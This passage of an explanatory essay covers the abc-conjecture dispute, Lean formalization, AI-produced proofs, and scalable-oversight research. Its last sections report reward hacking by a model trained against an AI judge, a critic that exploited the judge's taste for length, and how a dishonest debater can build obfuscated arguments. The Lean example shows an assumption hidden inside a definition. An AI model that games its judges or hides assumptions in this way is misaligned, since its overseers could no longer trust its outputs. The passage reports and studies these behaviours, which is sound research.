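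Yet some facts that involve addition still hold across the link. The sums of a multiple of 4 and a multiple of 6 are exactly the multiples of 2, the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6. One can find a greatest common divisor by multiplication alone, so the corresponding statement holds on the other side, whatever 4 and 6 are matched with. Under LANA's criterion, the two sides share a property if one can prove it on each side using only the linked data. Mochizuki needs to show that the two sides share the size of the pilot in this sense, up to a small error.

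The real lines with marked points cause a problem here because any one of them can be stretched to match another. In the example with l = 5 and h = 10, the q-pilot is a line with −10 marked and the Θ-pilot a line with −25 marked, so stretching the first by a factor of 2.5 carries −10 to −25. All basic prime-strips in the argument are isomorphic in this way. LANA therefore remarks that calling two of them "linked", in the sense that an isomorphism between them exists, is vacuous, and that the word needs a more precise definition before anyone can write it in Lean. This affects the input prime-strip link, on which Mochizuki's final step relies.

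As LANA reads Theorem 3.11, the algorithm takes in only the groups and units, and the marked point does not seem to affect the result. If so, the algorithm would return the same region whether −10 or −1,000 were marked on the line, and it is hard to see how that region could limit the mark's position. However, Mochizuki argues that the q-pilot's ring structure remains intact while the algorithm runs, which might give the mark some influence. LANA's members were still discussing how to reconcile the two claims.

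Mochizuki's papers say that the theory gives "two tautologically equivalent ways" to compute the q-pilot's log-volume. Reading it off directly gives −h, while running the algorithm gives a collection of possible values, all at most −2.5h + E. If the two ways are equivalent, −h must be one of the possible values, and the corollary follows. According to ZEN University, the papers do not clearly explain why the two computations are equivalent, or how to identify one of several possible outputs with the data that the input determines.

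LANA reports that there seems to be a point where the proof is not fully written. It has not decided whether this is a real gap or a limit of its members' understanding. It considers its question close to Scholze and Stix's criticism but different in several respects, particularly in taking Ind3 into account. Kedlaya goes further, attributing the apparent inconsistency of 2018 to a miscommunication. He considers the status of IUT unresolved and says he is prepared to spend "social capital" on persuading other arithmetic geometers if LANA reaches a positive conclusion.

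LANA's question is also close to the one Dupuy raised in 2020, when he could not find the comparison between the blurred region and the q-pilot. The LANA team had more help than he did, including more than a year of regular explanations from Hoshi. In his message for the March launch, Hoshi said he had to take seriously many members' feeling that there is an insurmountable wall, and that he had not yet completely fulfilled his role.

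### A contested lemma as a hypothesis

A small Lean file shows how code can be correct and still leave the disputed step open. It uses the example with l = 5 and doubles the inequalities to avoid fractions.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem height_bound (h E : ℝ) (outputs : Set ℝ)
    (bounded : ∀ v ∈ outputs, 2 * v ≤ -5 * h + 2 * E)
    (member : -h ∈ outputs) :
    3 * h ≤ 2 * E := by
  have key := bounded (-h) member
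  linarith
```

The first lines introduce the height h, the error E and a set of real numbers called `outputs`, which represents the possible log-volumes that the algorithm produces. The hypothesis `bounded` is that every number in the set is at most −2.5h + E, and the hypothesis `member` is that the q-pilot's log-volume, −h, belongs to the set. The conclusion, after the last colon, is the bound h ≤ E/1.5. The proof applies `bounded` to −h and uses `linarith`, a standard tool for inequalities, for the remaining arithmetic.

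Lean accepts this theorem, and nobody on either side of the dispute would object to it, but it does not prove that any elliptic curve has bounded height. To apply it to a particular curve, one has to supply the set and prove both hypotheses. With h = 10 and E = 6, `bounded` requires every value in the set to be at most −19, while `member` requires the set to contain −10. No set satisfies both, so the theorem cannot be applied to these numbers.

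Either hypothesis is easy to satisfy alone. `member` is trivial if `outputs` contains every real number, and `bounded` is trivial if `outputs` is empty, but in each case the other hypothesis is false. The difficulty is in finding one set that satisfies both, with E computed independently of h. Mochizuki is therefore right that the logic of the last step is simple, but his critics are asking for a proof of `member`.

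In a larger file, the contested hypothesis may not be so easy to spot. One can pack everything into a structure, Lean's way of bundling data together with the conditions they satisfy:

```lean
structure Comparison where
  h : ℝ
  E : ℝ
  outputs : Set ℝ
  bounded : ∀ v ∈ outputs, 2 * v ≤ -5 * h + 2 * E
  member : -h ∈ outputs

theorem height_bound' (C : Comparison) : 3 * C.h ≤ 2 * C.E :=
  height_bound C.h C.E C.outputs C.bounded C.member
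```

The second theorem seems to give the bound for every `Comparison` unconditionally, because the disputed claim is now part of the definition. Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on would show nothing unusual in either case, since a hypothesis is part of the statement and not an axiom. A reader has to open the definition of `Comparison` to find the assumption. In a formalization of IUT, the corresponding definitions would include Hodge theaters, prime-strips and the links between them, and an assumption about how input and output are related could be several definitions deep.

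Code of this kind is still useful. The papers spread the claim that the two computations are equivalent over many pages of explanation. In Lean, the claim has to become a line such as `member`, with a definite meaning, so each side can say whether it accepts that line and why. After San Diego, Topaz wrote such a skeleton, up to the problematic point, and shared it with Mochizuki's side. Mochizuki's group built on it to write code meant to fill the gap and went through the result with Topaz online.

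Mochizuki and Project LANA describe the outcome differently. Mochizuki writes that his code arose from trying to explain IUT to Lean experts who knew the theory only superficially, and that these attempts recreated the old vicious circles "in a generally friendly/productive nontoxic environment". He says the code undeniably records the logic of the final portion. Project LANA, apparently describing the same code, welcomes the exchange but finds that the code still contains many black boxes and that the wall remains. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the code may well record a valid deduction, as the miniature does, while the LANA members are asking for proofs of its assumptions.

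### What a complete proof would settle

A Lean proof of the abc conjecture itself would end the question of whether the conjecture is true. The statement is short enough for anyone who knows Lean to check:

```lean
def abcConjecture : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε →
    {t : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < t.1 ∧ 0 < t.2 ∧ Nat.Coprime t.1 t.2 ∧
      (∏ p ∈ (t.1 * t.2 * (t.1 + t.2)).primeFactors, (p : ℝ)) ^ (1 + ε)
        < (t.1 + t.2 : ℝ)}.Finite
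```

The pair t holds a and b, their sum is c, and the product over prime factors is the radical of abc. The definition does not involve Hodge theaters or any other part of IUT. If Lean's kernel accepted a proof of this statement from the standard axioms alone, a skeptic could accept the result without understanding the theory.

In a comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, Timothy Chow argues that anyone who understands Mochizuki's proof and is proficient in Lean can formalize it, provided the proof is correct and needs nothing beyond the usual axioms of set theory and Grothendieck's universes. People might go on arguing about labels and identifications, but Chow thinks those arguments would be secondary.

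A Lean proof of Corollary 3.12 alone would settle less. The corollary's statement depends on the definitions of the pilots, the containers and the indeterminacies, and mathematicians would have to agree that the formal versions match the papers. As Topaz said at the launch, Lean cannot check this for them. The proof would still change the dispute a great deal, because Dupuy and Hilado have already derived a Szpiro-type bound from the corollary without relying on Mochizuki's account.

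A failure to produce a Lean proof would not refute Mochizuki. As Chow points out, he could always blame the formalizers' incompetence or the inadequacy of Lean. A proof assistant cannot show that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing, except by verifying a disproof of the statement, and Chow doesn't think anybody believes that a disproof of abc exists. If the conjecture is true, no formal method can rule out that some text contains the ingredients of a proof for a sufficiently clever reader.

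This asymmetry is a matter of logic, but a failed attempt can still be evidence, depending on who made it. If outsiders had tried and given up, they could plausibly have misunderstood the theory. That explanation is less plausible for LANA, where Hoshi explains the theory to the team and Mochizuki answers its questions, and it would be very hard to maintain if Mochizuki's own group could not complete stage 1. Chow himself suggested that someone offer several million dollars for a Lean proof of abc. Either a proof would emerge, or the failure would eventually convince even non-mathematicians that there was none.

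Chow was also pessimistic because he saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side considered formalization feasible and worthwhile. Hoshi had already joined LANA when Chow wrote, though the project was still secret, and Mochizuki now has his own Lean project, so this is no longer an obstacle.

### The state of the work after the interim report

LANA's position in July 2026 was the same as at its launch in March. ZEN University says the team will next refine the remaining points until it can translate them into Lean, while continuing its dialogue with Mochizuki and its work on the library for anabelian geometry.

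The interim report is inconsistent about whether LANA released its own code. The introduction says in one place that the project released it on 17 July, and in another that the team decided not to publish it with this report. The second statement fits the press release of that day, which announces only the written document. Readers therefore have a detailed description of the wall in ordinary mathematical language, but not the Lean version that Topaz shared with Mochizuki's side.

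The report has not visibly shifted opinion outside the two groups. Spektrum wrote in August that hardly any experts still want to comment on the dispute, and that Mochizuki and Stix both refuse to speak to journalists.

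## Computer-checked proofs from AI that no one has read, compared with Mochizuki's

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof concerning the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, within about a day. The proof was far longer than Mochizuki's, and nobody had read it from end to end. Its author, who released it as Lean code, said he did not yet follow all of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

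For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ..., and it extends in a standard way to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a smooth estimate.

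On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He published no paper, only a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The library also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Serious work ran from 6 October to 16 November.

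The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built an auxiliary function with a repeated zero at each solution. A function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros, so there could not be many solutions. One finds repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced derivatives with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a newsletter post by thezvi with extracts from the note, gives the length as √X for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 transformations when X is a million.

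Alpöge wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. In a footnote he added that his account of the parts Claude had worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Mochizuki, by contrast, is sure of his argument but has not been able to convince most other experts of one corollary.

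### What the Lean and Mathlib communities checked

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the two organizations that support them, expressing "full confidence" in the proof. They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out on his blog on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The Spanish technology site Xataka summarizes the criteria as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

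The first question was the easiest, because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they put it there, along with much of the theory of these functions. It is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, whereas a Lean function must have a value everywhere. Details like this can ruin a formal statement. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a user who had posted an earlier, unrelated Lean "proof" of the hypothesis concedes that he had not understood how Lean handles such restrictions and had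 presented a sketch as finished.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same export, a file containing the proof without the surrounding code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, rebuilt the library in isolation, and his file matched byte for byte.

The third question is what the library's final theorem means. A library this large could contain its own version of the zeta function, differing from Mathlib's in a single symbol, or an assumption packed into a definition, as in the miniature `Comparison` structure above. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, so that nothing in Alpöge's 175,187 files could affect its meaning. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints the declaration in full and reports that two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that his theorem is the same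 statement.

Sutherland also checked that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which amount to a form of the axiom of choice and two rules about when things count as equal. An unproved step left in the code would have appeared as a fourth axiom. To further test whether the formal statement means what it should, he used the result to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

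Because Lean's kernel could itself have a bug, the community also ran the export through several independent checkers. Nanoda, written in Rust, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Lean4lean stopped at a computation limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. All these programs read the exported file, so malicious code in the original library could not have interfered with them.

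Some of these checks were still running when the communities announced their verdict. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log on 22 November showed the official kernel's check of the full export and an end-to-end run as unfinished. The joint statement, however, lists the official kernel among the checkers already used. The remaining risk is small, and Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at roughly zero.

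None of these checks depended on trusting Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* points out that his employer, Anthropic, had held the largest stock market flotation in history the day before he posted his note. Anthropic therefore had a large financial interest in good news. With an ordinary proof, skeptics would have asked who the referees were and whom they worked for, as they did about the IUT papers, but anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check on this one.

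### What the check leaves open

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has begun to gain general acceptance but has no paper. The abc conjecture is not one of the institute's problems, but Mochizuki's papers on it have been in a journal for more than five years and are still not generally accepted.

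The certified result covers the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families for which number theorists expect the same result to hold. Alpöge thinks his method will extend to more cases.

Computer checking establishes the theorem, but mathematicians do not yet know what they can learn from the proof and cannot yet use its ideas elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining its methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument drastically. Terence Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest. In an October lecture, he had argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

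Two of Alpöge's later remarks don't count against the proof, though they might sound like retractions. He had written that his attempts to get a readable text out of Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard reports that he later said it was a joke, but the checkers never used the page count. He also agreed with critics of the code's quality, calling it "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Superfluous or ugly code doesn't make a valid derivation invalid.

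### A human draft of the same theorem

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof for a wider class of functions that includes Dirichlet's. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months, and the two had expected to spend another year on it.

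Conrad, who also wrote the notes on the Oxford workshop, expected both Alpöge and Mochizuki to be able to explain the theorems they announced. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a newspaper report in which he called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. A formal proof makes an explanation less necessary for deciding whether a theorem is true, but people still need one to understand why it is true.

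Conrad described Masullo's approach as credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they noticed with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy works. The draft is also incomplete. On page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, and he says the draft is not ready to submit.

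Masullo's 940 pages are therefore in the position that IUT was in during 2012, except that he says which parts are missing, so readers can tell a known omission from a step they have failed to understand. Mochizuki presents his proof as complete, and his readers have disagreed for years about whether a step is missing or they have failed to understand it.

### AI proofs with a partial check or none

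On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, along with a paper and a Lean proof. Members of the Lean community tested the code with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. A checker cannot settle whether the theorem answers the original question, and mathematicians went on discussing this because OpenAI's version allows an outside force to push the fluid.

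A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Readers of the paper would therefore be studying an argument that Lean has not verified.

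OpenAI published several hundred more results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results, and TechCrunch reporter Aditya Mehta counts 719 manuscripts. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the text of those others, as they do with IUT, but an AI model may have written it, in which case they cannot invite the author to lecture.

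Then on 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders have less to examine than they did in 2021, when the journal PRIMS published Mochizuki's papers after its anonymous referees had approved them.

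### Formalizing mathematics that people already understand

Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a different kind of achievement, because mathematicians had understood and accepted Wiles's proof for three decades. The model proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used 29,500 of them in the final version, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. About 7 percent of the substantive code came from Anthropic's several earlier failed attempts. People gave only occasional high-level guidance. Buzzard had been leading a five-year project to formalize the same theorem, and de Moura recalls that he laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help. Buzzard now says that the code is sound enough for others to build on.

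Johan de Jong of Columbia started the Stacks Project in 2005, and its theorems depend on one another across thousands of pages. Axiom Math had to keep those connections intact while its AI agents translated the work into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks for themselves. A member of Axiom's staff said algebraic geometry, the field of Mochizuki's papers, had been a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics until then.

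Formalization had already ended one long dispute over an unreadable proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees reviewed it for four years and would say only that they were 99 percent certain. Hales responded by starting a project in January 2003 to have a computer check the whole argument, and finished it in August 2014.

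| Case | Length | Does anyone understand the argument? | Who checked it | Time to agreement | What one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, Mochizuki | 719 published pages | About ten people, by Mochizuki's count in 2021; other expert readers get stuck at Corollary 3.12 | Unnamed referees; Scholze and Stix; Project LANA | None after 14 years | The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 |
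| Kepler conjecture, Hales | Hundreds of pages plus large computations | Yes, in outline | Twelve referees, then a proof assistant | 16 years | The proof assistant and the formal statement |
| Riemann, Alpöge and Claude | 17 million lines | Not fully, including its author | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | One day | The checkers, the axioms and a short statement |
| Riemann, Masullo | 940-page draft | Its author; Conrad has read much of it | Conrad; readers using AI models | None yet | Main theorems not yet written out |
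| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages; 13 million lines in Lean | Yes | Referees, then Lean | About two years for Wiles's proof | For the Lean version, the same as for Alpöge's |
| Stacks Project | 7,654 pages; 16 million lines in Lean | Yes | Its readers since 2005, then Lean | Accepted before formalization | That thousands of formal definitions match the text |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | A paper; hundreds of thousands of lines in Lean | Mathematicians are still working through it | Lean community; Hansen's team | Agreement on the logic, not on the question | That the theorem is the one people meant |
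| Yang–Mills, OpenAI | 1,147 pages, unpublished | Unknown | Five physicists | None yet | Everything |

In these cases, agreement came quickly when outsiders could run a complete formal proof of a short statement. The length of the proof and how well its author understood it made little difference.

### What it means that nobody has formalized IUT

When Roberts discussed formalizing IUT in 2019, the lack of a Lean proof was not evidence about whether IUT was correct, since accepted theorems of similar difficulty had no Lean proof either. By the end of 2026, that was a much weaker excuse for not having one.

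A rough calculation shows that length is no longer a good explanation for why IUT has not been formalized. Axiom's agents wrote about 2,100 lines of Lean for each page of the Stacks Project. At that rate, the 719 pages of the IUT papers would need about 1.5 million lines, less than a tenth of Alpöge's library. That estimate is too low because IUT rests on Mochizuki's earlier papers, which nobody has formalized. Fermat's Last Theorem is a better guide to how much missing background adds. It took about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's proof, which would mean 72 million lines for IUT. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and at that speed 72 million would take about two months. Money need not be the obstacle either, since Anthropic has offered free access and grants to mathematicians who work on formalization.

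The natural reply is that IUT's definitions are the obstacle. An AI system can translate a 7,654-page reference work because each definition in it has one agreed meaning, but it cannot do the same for a passage whose meaning is in dispute. LANA's difficulty with the word "linked" supports this. A system that guessed at a definition could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues more generally that such a proof is worse than no proof.

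This is a good reply for Corollary 3.12, which has no agreed formal statement like the one the Riemann hypothesis has in Lean. That statement is a few symbols long, and people with no part in Alpöge's proof had written it down beforehand.

The reply does not work for the abc conjecture itself, whose Lean statement is as short as that of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library must contain an enormous number of definitions that nobody has examined, and the four checks did not need to examine them, because a bad definition inside a proof can only make the proof fail. Mochizuki's group could likewise define Hodge theaters and links however it liked, as long as the definitions led to a proof of the abc conjecture. The difficulty of IUT's definitions therefore explains why outsiders cannot formalize the theory from the papers, but not why the people who say they understand it have not done so.

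Incomplete understanding isn't much of a barrier to formalizers either. A June presentation on the website of Lean (2026) describes the project that inspired LANA, in which Johan Commelin's team checked a theorem about which Scholze still had "small lingering doubts". The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and found only minor errors. Commelin and the rest of LANA are still stuck on IUT. The two proofs are not equally hard, but the contrast fits the view that Mochizuki's text, unlike Scholze's, lacks some of the instructions formalizers need at one particular place.

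The lack of a Lean proof is still only moderate evidence against IUT. Mochizuki's Lean project is recent, and his group has not had the resources of Anthropic or Axiom. AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean unaided have existed for only months. The evidence will become stronger if his group has access to such systems for a year or two and still has not finished the first stage.

### Current AI models and Corollary 3.12

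No AI company or research group appears to have published a test of a current model on Corollary 3.12. The Lean presentation lists IUT among its projects, under Mochizuki's name, but does not mark it as completed.

One test would be to give a model the IUT papers and ask it for a Lean proof of the abc conjecture. A successful proof would not by itself show that Mochizuki's argument is correct, because the model might depart from the papers, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Someone would have to examine the Lean proof to see whether it compares the q-pilot with the Θ-pilot in the way he describes or reaches abc by another route.

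Failure would be weaker evidence, because a model's failure to prove something in a given month shows little about whether it is provable. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and by late November Claude and Alpöge had a proof. A more informative experiment would also give the model other long papers of comparable difficulty, some sound and some with a known gap, and test whether it completes the sound ones and gets stuck at the gap in the others.

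Models could also look for errors, as they did in Masullo's draft within hours. Asking several of them to read the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 would cost almost nothing. But if they reported a gap there, Mochizuki could reply that they had misunderstood his theory, as he has said of human readers who got stuck at the same point.

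## Judging a prover whose reasoning the judge cannot follow

When few people know a prover's theory, the prover can tell critics that they have misunderstood it. People who could not have produced the argument then have to decide whether to rely on it. People who want to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face the same problem, called scalable oversight. Most of their methods assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying.

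Computer scientists call a checking procedure complete if the judge accepts correct arguments, and sound if no prover can make the judge accept an incorrect one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), soundness has to hold against every possible prover, while a prover's success at convincing the judge is an average over many questions. Lean's kernel comes close to soundness, so nobody has to trust the author of a proof it accepts. A lecture audience is less reliable because a fluent speaker can keep it from noticing a gap.

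Checking is no longer easier than proving when an argument uses concepts that only the prover has and no formal version of it exists. Barnes and Christiano explained why in *Debate update* (2020), an account of experiments with human debaters. Experts have concepts that make short arguments possible, and they may trust those concepts from experience without being able to derive them from simpler principles. A strong chess player can see at a glance that a position is lost, while a proof for a beginner might run through thousands of variations. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in having 90 percent confidence far more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could verify. The judge must either learn the expert's concepts, which for IUT may take years and makes the judge Mochizuki's pupil, or find a way to check the argument without them.

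### Debate, and where the abc dispute got stuck

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to do this in 2018. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another of equal ability, the critic, attacks it in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. The prover submits a large change to a program, and the critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces the function step by step on that input. The critic disputes a step that calls a library, saying the library behaves differently. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can now check which version is installed without understanding the program.

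Each round replaces a claim with smaller ones and keeps only one. If every claim splits in two, twenty rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. The judge can reach the right verdict by examining only that step, provided the critic knows where to look.

The abc dispute began as a debate would, with the critics identifying the proof of Corollary 3.12 as the step they disputed. In a debate, Mochizuki would then have split the proof into smaller claims for them to choose from. Instead, Scholze and Stix restated it themselves as six identifications between copies of the real line, and objected that the six do not fit together. Mochizuki replied that this was not his argument. The two sides then had to settle whether the restatement matched the original, a larger question than the one they started with, because it involved the whole theory leading up to the corollary.

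A judge who cannot follow the mathematics cannot settle the dispute by looking at how the two sides behave. Aberdein cites Colin Rittberg's finding that the critics want Mochizuki to be humbler about his failure to explain the proof, while he wants them to be humbler in how they approach it. Aberdein sees the same symmetry in their persistence, since from Mochizuki's point of view Scholze gave up studying the theory too early, and from Scholze's, Mochizuki has defended it for too long.

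Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem in their experiments, where a dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the organizers save a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know which part of the argument is under attack. The debater must therefore settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction. Scholze's complaint that one cannot tell whether an object in the proof refers to the q-values or the Θ-values is also about ambiguity, though the ambiguity may be unintentional.

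By Mochizuki's own count, about ten people understand his theory well. A judge could send each of them the same written question, such as what the Θ-link carries across when the q-pilot enters the algorithm, and ask them to answer without conferring. Disagreement would show that the disputed claim did not yet have a fixed meaning, though the corollary could still be false if they all agreed.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

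The best recent evidence on whether debate helps people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

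Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and participants could question it, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Most IUT workshops resemble the single-adviser version, since the speakers accept the theory. Still, participants who had read a debate were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, and guessing between two statements would make them wrong 50 percent of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

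AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, where debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. In the abc case, everyone can read the papers, and the two sides disagree about what they mean.

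AI systems trained to win debates may learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval rose during training while the share of correct answers fell, a failure known as reward hacking. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward according to the votes.

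Debate kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without a critic, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two. Kenton and colleagues consider the judge's stability more important than the two-point gain in accuracy.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped. A judge therefore has to examine a critic's objection as carefully as the prover's argument.

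### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if the critic can locate the flaw. In experiments on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated argument problem. To build such an argument, the debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the assumptions will be false, but the debater does not know which ones.

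Prime numbers give a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The prover divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows from the test that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but cannot tell which without making progress on factoring the number, which may be infeasible. If the critic guesses a range and the prover divides it into ten again, the chance that the critic's chosen range still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million.

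An honest prover with a long, correct argument may look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. The critic says there must be an error somewhere, but every step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. This holds if the argument is short or would survive a few errors.

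IUT fits this description only in part. Scholze, Dupuy, Project LANA and the readers who wrote to Conrad all got stuck at the same short passage, so the critics can say more than that there is an error somewhere. The description fits that passage better, since Scholze has said that it is too unclear to fully justify where and how it breaks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by having the critic, whom they call the estimator, give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90 percent chance of being true, although the main claim is false. The prover must choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover who does not know where the factor is will usually choose a true claim,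 for which 90 percent is only ten points too low. In the next round the error is about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so a prover earns very little from an obfuscated argument. In the last round, a person decides a claim small enough to judge directly.

The estimator can provably do this with computing power not much greater than the prover's. But an honest prover can lose if the argument is delicate, so the guarantee for honest provers requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's chance of failing is at most ρ times the largest chance that any one of its subclaims fails.

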